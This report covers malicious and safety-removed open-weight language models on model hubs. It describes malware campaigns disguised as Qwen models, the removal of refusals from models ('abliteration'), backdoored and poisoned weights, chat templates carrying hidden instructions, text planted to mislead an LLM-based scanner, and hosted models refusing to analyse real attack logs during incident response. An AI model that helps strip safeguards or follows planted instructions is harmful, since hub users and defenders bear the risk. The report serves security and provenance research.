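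### Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency

The clearest evidence of actual victims comes from a campaign that Pluto Security uncovered in October. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The attackers disguised them as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards, which are useful for mining cryptocurrency. The malicious code ran before the model loaded if the user had allowed custom Python code.

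The most downloaded repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of the operating system and removed any rival miners it found. Some versions also opened a connection that let the attacker control the machine, so deleting the miner would not necessarily have made the machine safe.

This repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto Security warned that download counts don't measure infections, but it found that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in a cryptocurrency called Pearl. The researchers also watched nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

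Hugging Face and ModelScope deleted the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories from the same campaign appeared within days. When Pluto Security published its findings, Hugging Face had blocked the main malicious model, but a copy under another account was still available.

None of the reported names in this campaign suggests a model with its refusals removed. The targets were people who wanted a small, official-looking model to test a server, not people looking for an uncensored chat model.

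### Earlier cases

For several years, most malicious models that researchers reported were pickle files. In February 2024, JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code when someone loaded them. A year later, heise online's *Hugging Face* described two models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the user's computer. They looked more like a demonstration than a working campaign, but the hub's scanners had not flagged them. The security company Rapid7 also found attackers using pickle files on Hugging Face to deliver remote-access trojans.

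Not every file in these older collections was a real attack. At least one of the samples used to test PickleBall was harmless, and others may have been experiments. A count of "malicious models" can therefore include demonstrations and errors as well as working malware.

Pickle attacks continued in 2026. In *Malicious ML Model Report*, Ali (2026) describes a repository whose pickle files searched the computer for sensitive data and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had marked it unsafe by 5 May, but anyone could still download it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) covers a fake model that stayed online for at least three days in March, until after its discoverer reported it.

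A fake repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in May 2026. Its instructions were to download everything and run a script, so the attack did not require a dangerous model format. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and Discord accounts.

HiddenLayer linked that repository to six others, which a different account had uploaded on 24 April with a nearly identical script. Only one of the six was labelled uncensored, and five had "GGUF" in their names. The malicious part was the Python script beside the model, so a user who downloaded only a GGUF file and opened it in llama.cpp would not have run it.

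### How common are malicious models?

The scan found five malicious repositories among 226,310 GGUF repositories, or about 1 in 45,000. Dividing by all 3.27 million repositories in the scan would give a misleadingly low rate, because the scan looked for attacks specific to GGUF files, which most repositories don't contain.

The rate is higher among safety-removed models. 10a Labs counted 8,164 compressed copies of them up to early March 2026, and five in 8,164 is about 1 in 1,600. This figure is rougher than the first because the malicious models date from November, when there were probably many more copies. If producers kept making about 338 originals a month and each was still redistributed 2.4 times on average, there would have been around 15,000 copies by late November, and the rate would have been about 1 in 3,000. That projection ignores deletions and assumes that new models are redistributed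 as often as old ones.

| Compared with | Number of repositories | Rate for five malicious models |
|---|---|---|
| All GGUF repositories in the scan | 226,310 | 1 in 45,000 |
| Compressed safety-removed copies to March 2026 | 8,164 | 1 in 1,600 |
| The same, projected to November 2026 | About 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

The count of five is a minimum, because a scan finds only the patterns it looks for. Düzgün searched for suspicious templates and for data hidden in GGUF files, so the scan would have missed a backdoor in the weights. It also could not have counted the Qwen2 miners, which relied on Python code, or anything hosted only on Ollama or ModelScope.

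A scan also shows only what is online that day. The first of the five models appeared on 21 November and all five were gone by 29 November, so the same scan on 20 or 29 November would have found none of them. If malicious uploads usually last about a week, the number uploaded in a year could be many times the number online on any one day.

Audits that count different things give different rates. The dangerous templates in *Canary* amount to about 1 in 7,700 models, nearly six times Düzgün's rate. But Düzgün would probably have classed at least one of them as an experiment and excluded it.

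A particular user's risk can differ from these rates because people don't pick repositories at random. Someone who always downloads from a redistributor with thousands of working conversions would have been unlikely to choose Mir2k, whose account was four days old when it made its templates malicious. But a user who searches for the newest uncensored version of a popular model, before any established account has converted it, could face a higher-than-average risk.

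### Do attackers prefer the "uncensored" label?

The November scan suggests that malicious models are disproportionately likely to be labeled as safety-removed. Safety-removed copies made up roughly 4% to 7% of GGUF repositories, depending on which total repository count is right, yet all five malicious models had the label. If a label had been chosen at random in those proportions for each of the two accounts that uploaded them, the chance of both getting this one would have been below 0.5%.

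Attackers may also choose this label because users who want Qwen without refusals nearly always have to accept an altered file from someone other than Alibaba, which publishes the official version. KIberblick advises particular care with such models for this reason, but notes that the label does not make a model harmful.

Five models are still too few to establish a preference. Three were the same file under different names, and the other two came from one account, so they reflect the choices of only two attackers. Attackers also don't choose labels at random, and may simply copy whatever is new and popular. Calculating how unlikely the pattern is in these five models would test the idea on the same data that suggested it.

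Mir2k's other repositories also weaken the case for a preference for the "uncensored" label. The 12 empty ones had names such as Qwen4-27B and DeepSeek-V4, with nothing about removed refusals. Local Model Watch suggests that the account was preparing to add malicious files when people began searching for those models. If so, it planned to use ordinary names far more often than "uncensored" ones.

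The other cases from 2026 point the same way:

| Case | What the uploads posed as | Labelled as safety-removed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mir2k, November | Altered Qwen3.5-9B and Inkling 2 Mini | Both |
| timdedid, November | Qwen3 for security work | All three on Hugging Face; not the Ollama copy |
| JFrog's case, November | Llama 3.2 and Mistral | No |
| Pluto Security's case, September–October | Small Qwen2 test models | No |
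| HiddenLayer's case, April–May | OpenAI's Privacy Filter and six popular models | One of seven |
| Ali's case, May | Test weights | No |
| Reverse shell, March | Qwen2 | No |

This sample contains only what researchers happened to look for and publish, so it is not representative, but it does show that attackers use many kinds of bait. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (small web applications hosted on the site) promoting fake video game cheats. Those attackers targeted people who wanted something they could not get from an official source, although the product was not a language model.

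A better test would compare labelled and unlabelled GGUF copies from unofficial accounts and count separate attackers instead of repositories. It would need repeated scans over many months, including uploads the hub had since removed.

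## Can a user verify where a model came from and what was changed?

A user can often confirm which official model a download is based on, but can seldom find out about every change made to it. Users usually start with the uploader's own description, and most descriptions leave out a lot.

### What uploaders disclose

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) surveyed altered copies of four small models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and DeepSeek. They collected 2,688 copies from Hugging Face in January 2026 and kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained words related to fine-tuning or safety. They then used a language model to judge what each card documented.

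| What the card documents | Cards | Share of 1,298 |
|---|---|---|
| The task the copy is for | 1,067 | 82% |
| The method | 1,060 | 82% |
| The training dataset | 362 | 28% |
| Safety aims or measures | 147 | 11% |

Only 65 cards covered all four subjects. The shares for altered models in general are probably lower, because the keyword search removed the cards with the least information. If none of the removed cards named a dataset, 13% of all 2,688 copies would have a card that named one.

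Even a card that mentions safety may not reassure users. Han and Takahashi's list of the models they tested counts a statement that the producer removed refusals as a safety note. The list also includes a Qwen3.5-27B-abliterated that an account called wangzhang made with a tool called Abliterix. This is a separate edit from the model in the gsting repository, which has the same name and carries huihui-ai's card. People who search for this name can therefore get different edits of Qwen without noticing.

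Across Hugging Face as a whole, a model's origin is often undocumented too. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60% of models there have no documented parent. Some of these have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined about 152,000 models, nearly all with at least one like. They could link only 26% to an identifiable training dataset, even after counting datasets declared for a model's ancestors. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that a third of models had no model card, and that half of the existing cards had fewer than about 240 words.

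The pages of popular models also leave out a lot of information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used software to read the pages of 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The software found a dataset for 39% of them, limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. It found a statement of intended use for none of them, probably because it can't recognise one.

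One completed field on a model's page can reveal a lot about the model. Lin and colleagues describe ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, whose page does not mention whether the model has safeguards. But the uploader listed a training dataset known for harmful content, and the model answered 93% of harmful requests in tests.

These audits count only missing entries, so they don't show how often a declared base model is wrong. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, Hugging Face does not verify the entries. In a 2024 case they mention, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project had largely copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They point out that such discoveries have depended on someone with the right skills having spare time.

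### A provenance audit of two abliterated models

Undisclosed differences are often accidents. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) wanted to measure whether abliteration affects how a model makes decisions, which required pairs of models that differed only in abliteration. Fafuła paired Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3 30B each with its abliterated copy from huihui-ai. Fafuła hashed every weight file, configuration file, tokenizer and chat template, compared the official and altered versions, and checked whether both received the same text for each prompt.

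The two Qwen models had different weights and chat templates, but their configuration and tokenizer files were identical. Despite the different templates, both models received the same number of tokens in each of the 1,080 comparisons.

The altered Gemma came with an older chat template than Google's. The older template mishandled the message format that Fafuła's software used, so the system prompt reached the model inside brackets and programming symbols, with its line breaks turned into visible characters. The model still produced plausible answers. Fafuła threw out the model's run and repeated all 5,400 decisions with Google's template.

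Nothing suggests that huihui-ai meant to do this. Google may have updated its template after huihui-ai copied it. A redistributor who converted the altered Gemma to GGUF could have passed on the old template without knowing, and a user would probably have blamed any odd answers on abliteration.

An earlier pilot seemed to show that abliteration removes a model's doubt, but most of that finding disappeared when Fafuła repeated the comparison with unquantized models. The pilot's official and altered copies had been quantized with different software, and the pilot also involved a patched template and a transplanted part of the network. It had too many faults to tell which one caused the false finding.

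Fafuła concludes that such errors are "the rule, not the exception" in studies of community models. Two errors in one project are weak evidence for that claim, and the Qwen pair counts against it. But the audit shows how much checking it takes to rule out accidental differences. The audit could not establish that removing refusals was the only change to the weights, because huihui-ai has not fully published its procedure.

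### What a matching hash proves

Checking a hash, the fingerprint of a file's contents, takes three steps:

1. A program reads every byte of the file and runs a fixed calculation on them. The common SHA-256 calculation turns a file of any size into 64 letters and digits.
2. The user finds a reference hash, either on the hub or by running the same calculation on a trusted copy.
3. The user compares the two.

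If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, they are identical for all practical purposes, because nobody has found two different files that share one. Comparing the hashes of gsting's weight files with those of huihui-ai's could therefore show whether gsting's weights are a faithful copy. KIberblick also used a hash to recognise timdedid's malicious file on Ollama without downloading it.

A mismatch is much less informative. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, so comparing hashes can't distinguish a corrected typo from a hidden backdoor. The two Qwen templates in Fafuła's audit would fail a hash comparison even though they did the same job. Splitting the same weights into a different number of files would also change the hashes.

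A safety-removed model's weights inevitably differ from the official ones, so hashes are more useful for checking the configuration and chat template, which a producer has no reason to alter when abliterating a model.

Most home users can't use a hash to link their download to the official release. Conversion to GGUF and quantization change the stored bytes, so the hash would differ even if nobody had otherwise altered the model. If a redistributor published the exact software version and settings, someone else might be able to repeat the conversion and get the same file. That would link the GGUF file to the producer's weights, but it would not show what the producer had done to them.

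### Testing whether one model descends from another

Fine-tuning, abliteration and quantization change a model's weights without erasing their overall pattern. Researchers can therefore test for descent even when no hash matches.

Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that can check which official model a GGUF file came from. It downloads samples from fixed positions in the file's weights, converts quantized values back to ordinary numbers, and compares them with the same positions in 37 official models. A score of 1 means the weights have the same pattern, and 0 means they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its official parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool needed only 149 megabytes of the 4.4-gigabyte file.

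In a larger test, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 models with a known origin, including one Dolphin model. It made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, although the true false-match rate could still be almost 3% (at 95% confidence).

The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For one merge of three models in the proportions 36%, 34% and 30%, its estimates were all within about one percentage point. But the user has to supply a list of possible parents, and if a real parent is missing, the tool divides that parent's share among more distant ancestors.

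*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models were trained separately. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, and shuffling them would not change the model's behavior if the connections were adjusted to match. Two separately trained models start from different random numbers, so there is no reason for the 17th unit in one to resemble the 17th unit in the other. Fine-tuning, by contrast, leaves the units in place. The test measures how well units in the same positions match, then calculates the exact probability that separately trained models would match that well by chance.

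Zhu and colleagues applied their test for related models to all 210 pairs among 21 models with the Llama 2 design. It identified all 69 related pairs, and it still worked on a model made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens. Someone hiding a model's origin could defeat the test by shuffling the model's units, so the researchers made a more robust version that first puts the units back in matching order. This version worked despite shuffling and even the retraining of entire layers, but it does not give an exact probability.

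Other methods of comparing weights differ in how reliable they are after a model is changed. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, report a method whose score stayed the same when they disguised a model without affecting its behaviour. The method also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models, three as related and seven as unrelated. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that extensive fine-tuning clearly weakened two older measures on some models.

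Some tests need only a model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models random prompts with no obvious continuation and compared the next token each model produced. Unrelated models sometimes agree by chance, so they also measured how often the suspected derivative agreed with a group of other models. They classed a model as derived only if it agreed with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any of the others.

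Researchers tried a test for whether one model was derived from another on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90% and 95% of the models it identified as derived were, and it found 80% to 90% of all the derived models. The test can make errors when independent developers train on similar data, or when fine-tuning greatly changes a model's behaviour. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to fool it.

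This kind of test suits someone who can't see the weights, such as a subscriber to the role-play service that renamed two Dolphin models. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another test that uses a model's output. That test requires the original developer's training data and is expensive to run, so it is mainly useful to developers.

| Test | What the tester needs | Result | Important limit |
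|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Part of the weights | 13 of 13 parents found; no false matches in 107 comparisons | Cannot tell a 4-bit copy from a light fine-tune |
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Both models' weights | All 69 related pairs found among 210 | Fails if someone shuffles the units |
| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' weights | Ten Llama 2 models sorted correctly | Works only for models with compatible designs |
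| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and other models | 5–10% of positive results wrong; 10–20% of derived models missed | Assumes nobody is hiding the origin |

### Why proof of descent is not proof of safety

A descent test has to recognise a model's parent even after ordinary fine-tuning, so it also tolerates many malicious changes. The poisoned Qwen models in the *SilentCall* study were descended from Qwen, so they would probably pass.

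Bin Adil and Aamir's tool gave one fine-tuned Llama 2 model a similarity of 0.9998 to its parent and mislabelled it as a quantized copy. At 4 bits and below, the noise from quantization is about as large as the effect of light fine-tuning, so the tool can't distinguish them. A positive result for a 4-bit copy of an abliterated Qwen would confirm that the model came from Qwen but reveal very little about what the producer or redistributor had done.

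A test for shared origin can also mislead users. It should link the abliterated models from huihui-ai and wangzhang because both descend from Qwen3.5-27B, even though different people edited them. Comparing hashes is a better way to find out whether one repository is a copy of another.

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's answers. The new model can inherit the other's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights, so tests that compare weights will not show that the two are related.

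Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list merged models and deliberate concealment among the unsolved problems in tracing a model's origins in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They also estimate that mapping how models are related on a hub the size of Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Checking one download against one suspected parent takes much less computation, so the size of the hub matters less to an individual user.

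### What a signature adds

A cryptographic signature shows that whoever controls a particular key or account signed a set of files, and that the files have not changed since. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced free software for signing models of any size or format. It came from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. The process has three steps:

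1. The publisher's software hashes every file and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
2. The publisher signs the manifest with a private key, or logs in to an account through Sigstore, a service that records signatures in a public log.
3. The downloader's software calculates the hashes again and checks that they match the manifest and that the signature belongs to the expected signer.

The user has to know which signer to expect. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* requires the signer's claimed identity and the service the signer used to log in. If an impostor registers a similar name and the user enters that name, the check will succeed.

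A valid signature is also no evidence that the model was harmless when it was signed. Mir2k could have signed its models with either the clean template or the malicious one, and both signatures would have been valid.

### Signing under a pseudonym

The OpenSSF software accepts certificates and keys that people create themselves, so a producer can sign models without giving a real name. If huihui-ai signed its releases this way, a user could still check a copy on gsting's page, or on another hub, without trusting whoever uploaded it. Users could also tell whether a new model came from the same source as the ones they had been using for two years.

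Signing can help if an attacker takes over an account, depending on where the producer keeps the key. Someone who stole huihui-ai's Hugging Face password without its signing key could upload a malicious file but could not sign it as huihui-ai. This protection is weaker if the hub signs uploads automatically, because whoever controlled the account could probably get a valid signature too. OpenSSF tested a prototype of automatic signing with Kaggle, Google's model hub.

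A user cannot tell from a pseudonymous signature who to hold responsible. A producer who publishes something harmful can abandon the name and create a new key in minutes. The signature is about as trustworthy as the pseudonym's reputation, which depends mostly on what users can see.

A producer's signature also can't verify a model that a redistributor has converted, because the hashes in the manifest refer to the original files. Mradermacher could sign its own GGUF files, which would let users confirm that the conversion came from mradermacher, but they would still have to take its word that it started from huihui-ai's weights and made no changes beyond the conversion.

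By 2026 some company-run catalogues had adopted signing. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue, and OpenSSF reports that Kaggle has integrated the OpenSSF signing format. But users get most safety-removed models from Hugging Face and Ollama. Casper and colleagues checked the technical documentation of ten popular text-model families from 2025, and none of it mentioned provenance techniques as a safeguard. Some of the developers may still have used them, since NVIDIA, which signs its models, was one of the ten.

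### Build records and bills of materials

With a build record, a user could trace a converted GGUF file back to the producer's weights and then to Alibaba's. The record lists the hashes of the input files, the software and settings used, and the hashes of the output files.

Erfan and colleagues describe several systems that create these records for training. During training, AIBoMGen signs a record that includes the datasets and software environment. Atlas and Laminator use special hardware to confirm that the recorded process is the one that ran. Without such hardware, a redistributor could lie about the input when writing the record.

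Casper and colleagues also discuss cryptographic proofs that a developer trained a model in a particular way, but these still take far too much computation for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data. Abliteration and conversion need much less computation than training, so recording them should too. An accurate record would still only establish which steps took place, and the model could be compromised if one of those steps was fine-tuning on a dataset with a hidden backdoor.

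An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and licence. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the G7's first guidance on what such an inventory should contain. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the guidance will probably change as AI develops. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) says the guidance is voluntary, unlike parallel duties under the EU's AI Act. An anonymous volunteer who modifies a model therefore has little reason to follow it.

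Software can generate a bill of materials from a model's public page, but it can't supply what the uploader left out. Erfan and colleagues generated one for each of the 97,940 models they studied. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that these inventories will be useless for audits until researchers can reliably recover the missing information.

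Many of the 269 models tied for the highest score were GGUF copies. Redistributors can score well by filling in the fields the software checks for, such as the licence and links to other pages. The score does not measure whether those entries are true, so a redistributor who named the wrong base model would lose no points.

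## What do model hubs check, and what do they remove?

Hugging Face scans every uploaded file for malicious code, but a file that fails usually stays online with a warning. Most removals happen under a separate content policy, which the hub applies case by case. Neither process establishes whether a model's weights are clean or its description is true.

### What happens after an upload

A scan starts whenever someone commits a change, or saves a new version of a file to the repository. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the scan can take a few minutes, and the file then gets an "ok" or "infected" badge. A missing badge doesn't mean the file passed, because the file may still be waiting or its scan may have failed. People who download a new model within minutes of its release are the most likely to find files without badges.

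Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes two kinds of scan. One uses ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, which catches many dangerous files but not pickle attacks. The other lists the functions a pickle file imports, without running the file, and highlights any that look suspicious. The hub shows this list to visitors. The page warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and makes the user responsible for the final decision. It also recommends loading files from people the user trusts, which is little help to someone choosing between pseudonymous producers.

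That page dates from when safetensors was new, and Hugging Face has since brought in outside scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog, code inside model weights isn't always malicious, so JFrog's scanner analyses what the code would do. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI, another security company, describes a scanner for pickle, Keras and other formats. Cisco announced that it would scan every public file with an updated ClamAV. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025) added its own results, which visitors can read before they download a file.

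Using more scanners can also produce conflicting results. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* explains that Hugging Face can mark a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's product does not, and vice versa.

By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned models in 1.41 million repositories. Its report *4M Models Scanned* lists 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or nearly 4% of the repositories if each held one model. The rate of real attacks is almost certainly far lower, because a suspicious issue need not be malicious.

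### Does a warning stop the download?

If a scan finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it, but people can still download it. In *About unsafe file on hugging face*, Harsh12 asked whether such a flag could end an account and was told that it is only a warning to users and the owner. Hugging Face's own *unsafe-model*, a deliberately unsafe example, still lists its flagged file more than two years after upload. Ali's malicious repository from May 2026 also remained available after the hub had marked it unsafe.

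Hugging Face can also disable a repository. It disabled Mir2k's and timdedid's models after Düzgün published the findings, so that case is evidence that it responded quickly to an outside report, not that its scanning is effective.

Hugging Face's *Moderation* lists four reasons users can give for reporting a repository: an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or "other". Malware has no separate category, but Hugging Face gives a separate email address for security concerns. Each report opens a public discussion, which can warn other visitors before the hub acts. The discussion also alerts the uploader, and people who get a copy from a redistributor won't see it.

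Neither a signature badge nor gated access shows that a file is harmless, though both are easy to mistake for safety checks. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes a "Verified" badge for changes that carry a valid signature. Like the verification of an organisation's name, this badge helps to establish who published a file. Gated access controls who can download files, whatever they contain, by requiring visitors to accept conditions first.

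### How accurate are pickle scanners?

In their study of pickle files, Qin and colleagues also compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, in October 2026, using 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. One of the three was PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses for pickle files.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
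| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 seconds |

The two error rates count only the files that each scanner managed to scan, so they overstate how well the existing scanners perform. None of the three could scan seven of the malicious files. PickleScan's 0% miss rate therefore leaves out at least seven of the 92 attacks, and a user who saw no result for those files would have had no warning.

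PickleScan's false alarms matter more in everyday use. If one pickle file in 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan would raise nearly 2,900 alarms for every 10,000 files scanned, and about ten of those would be real attacks. DITTO's error rate would produce about 80 alarms. No hub could reasonably block every file that PickleScan flags, which helps explain why Hugging Face relies on warnings.

The rate is high because the three existing scanners flag a file based on the names of the functions it imports. Many YOLO image-recognition models, for instance, use a Python function called getattr to rebuild one of their parts. An attacker could use the same function, so all three scanners flag it. DITTO instead simulates the loading process without running any risky step, records how the file would use each suspicious function, and passes that record to a language model, which judges whether the file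 is just rebuilding a model.

Qin and colleagues also examined Hugging Face's own labels. Of 8,859 recent files from popular repositories with a scan result, the hub had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them harmless. The label is sometimes right, since Ali's malicious repository had it. The sample also covered only repositories with over 1,000 monthly downloads, where malicious files are probably rarer than among obscure uploads. But users who see "caution" on a third of popular pickle files will soon learn to ignore it.

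The researchers included those 21 files among the harmless ones, which slightly inflates PickleScan's false-positive rate. Without them, PickleScan would still have flagged about 27% of the harmless files.

DITTO's results depend heavily on the language model that makes the judgement. The figures in the table come from a version of DeepSeek-V4. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no real damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might plant text in a file to mislead the language model. DITTO caught the attack the one time they tried this, but a single test is too little to show whether it would do so reliably.

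Most people who run safety-removed models at home use GGUF files, which contain no pickle, so even a perfect pickle scanner would make little difference to them. However, JFrog lists GGUF among the formats its product can scan for malicious code.

### What the scans leave out

A clean scan means only that no scanner recognised malicious code. The model can still have a backdoor in its weights, a chat template with hidden instructions or a false entry for its base model.

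Hugging Face's malware and pickle scans check a model's files but do not test whether the model behaves as its model card claims. Every file can get an "ok" badge even if the producer wrongly claims that abliteration left the model's abilities intact or that the model refuses only a few requests.

A warning on Hugging Face doesn't carry over to copies of the file on other hubs, as the Ollama copy of timdedid's model showed. ModelScope deleted accounts from the fake Qwen2 campaign, so it removes some malicious uploads. Neither case shows how Ollama or ModelScope scans new files, so a model there may not have passed the checks that Hugging Face describes.

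### What the content policy prohibits

Hugging Face's content policy covers a model's purpose as well as any malware in its files. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, reproduces the most relevant wording in *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*. The policy prohibits content designed to "disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. It also prohibits offering rewards for likes.

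A safety-removed model doesn't automatically break these rules. Stokel-Walker points out that a producer can remove a model's safeguards without designing the model for attacks. The wording on malicious code is broader, since a model that will write a virus on request arguably generates one. But a strict reading of that wording would also cover many unmodified models that write code well.

Another clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, could have wider consequences. It requires uploaders to take "appropriate steps" to minimise the risk that people could use their content to produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing every refusal from a model is close to the opposite. ConductAtlas presents this as a duty on all users but elsewhere describes it as a rule for Australian users, so it is unclear whom it covers.

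Hugging Face can enforce its policy by removing content, disabling access to it, or suspending or closing the uploader's account. An uploader who disagrees can complain. According to ConductAtlas, one clause also lets Hugging Face moderate content outside the listed categories but sets no criteria or process for doing so.

Hugging Face has used this discretion for several years. In *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), it made consent a central value and said it would intervene in conflicts between users and repository authors "only when necessary". Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the tensions in each context instead of applying one fixed rule. This approach can adapt to new kinds of model, but it makes decisions hard to predict.

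### One removal in October

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed an altered version of GLM-5.3, a large Chinese open-weight model, from the account Audnai. The altered model's name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed this model and left others up.

In November, Audnai still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the hub, which users could access only after accepting conditions, and an "unrestricted" version of Kimi K3.1. Other accounts advertised models for cyberattacks. One producer claimed to have tested its model by generating working ransomware and keyloggers, which record what a person types. Huihui-ai had a collection with "OffSec" (short for offensive security) in its name.

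Marketing can't fully explain Hugging Face's decision on the October model, because several models with similar marketing remained. The hub may respond mainly to complaints, or may not have got to the others yet.

Sonatype's *AI Model Security* describes an earlier case in which Hugging Face disabled GPT-4chan, a text model, because people could intentionally use it to produce hate speech, spam and harassment. The hub still hosts 6,500 or more models with tags such as "abliterated". A large share of these could also be abused, which suggests that Hugging Face does not treat potential abuse alone as enough reason to remove them.

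When a hub judges a model by its marketing, producers can avoid removal by choosing a milder name and saying less about what they changed, without altering the weights. Model cards already omit a great deal, and this kind of enforcement gives producers a reason to withhold more from downloaders.

### Remove, label, restrict or host freely?

The case for removing these models from hubs rests on what they can do and how easily people can get them. Stokel-Walker cites an Anthropic test from September in which GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request after researchers removed its safety restrictions. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, calls abliterated models "certainly problematic" because they give anyone access to nearly the best available capability. The counterterrorism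 researcher who told NPR about possible police uses also described abliterated models that respond enthusiastically to the idea of building a bomb, and worried about their effect on someone with no other social contact.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops the refusal-removal program Heretic, takes the opposite view. Weidmann describes the result as "an answering machine" and, in NPR's report, compares AI to a search engine, which people can use for many purposes. The comparison works for a model that repeats public facts, but is weaker for one that writes and tests new attack code, which a search engine doesn't do.

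When Hugging Face staff investigated a break-in to the company's systems in July 2026, commercial models blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands, so they ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers instead. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves, but adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The incident only indirectly supports hosting safety-removed models, because GLM-5.2 was an official release that worked without abliteration.

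A common objection to removing models is that copies persist elsewhere. Users of Civitai, a hub for image models, began organising on Discord to archive its models after the site indicated that it had to change its content policy. They sped up when Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, and they uploaded copies of those models to Hugging Face. 404 Media reported the result in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Many safety-removed language models also have copies on OpenCSG and ModelScope.

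Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees that as different from offering finished models to everyone on a large hub. This seems right, since many people who would download a file with one click would not search several other sites for it or edit a very large model on rented hardware. Civitai's users had advance notice, whereas a hub that removed a model soon after its upload would leave less time for copying, although redistributors often copy models within days.

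Removal therefore probably deters casual users more than determined ones. It also disadvantages people with legitimate reasons to want these models, because they may end up with a copy from a site that shows no scan results, and without the producer's original files to compare it with.

Hubs can also label or restrict a model instead of removing it, but both measures have gaps. Producers add the "abliterated" tag voluntarily, and redistributors may drop it. Ollama's "qwen3-1.7b-cyber", for example, lacks the uncensored label that the model has elsewhere. Gated access fails once one person accepts the conditions and republishes the files. Some of the popular GGUF copies in *ggufdoctor*'s survey came from originals behind a licence agreement.

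GitHub faces a similar choice with hacking tools. Its policy *Active Malware or Exploits* allows code with both harmful and legitimate uses, and supports publishing it for security research. In rare cases, GitHub may restrict such code to stop an ongoing, widespread attack. Under *Synthetic Media and AI Tools*, GitHub considers a project's configuration and marketing, among other factors, when assessing AI tools that produce certain prohibited material.

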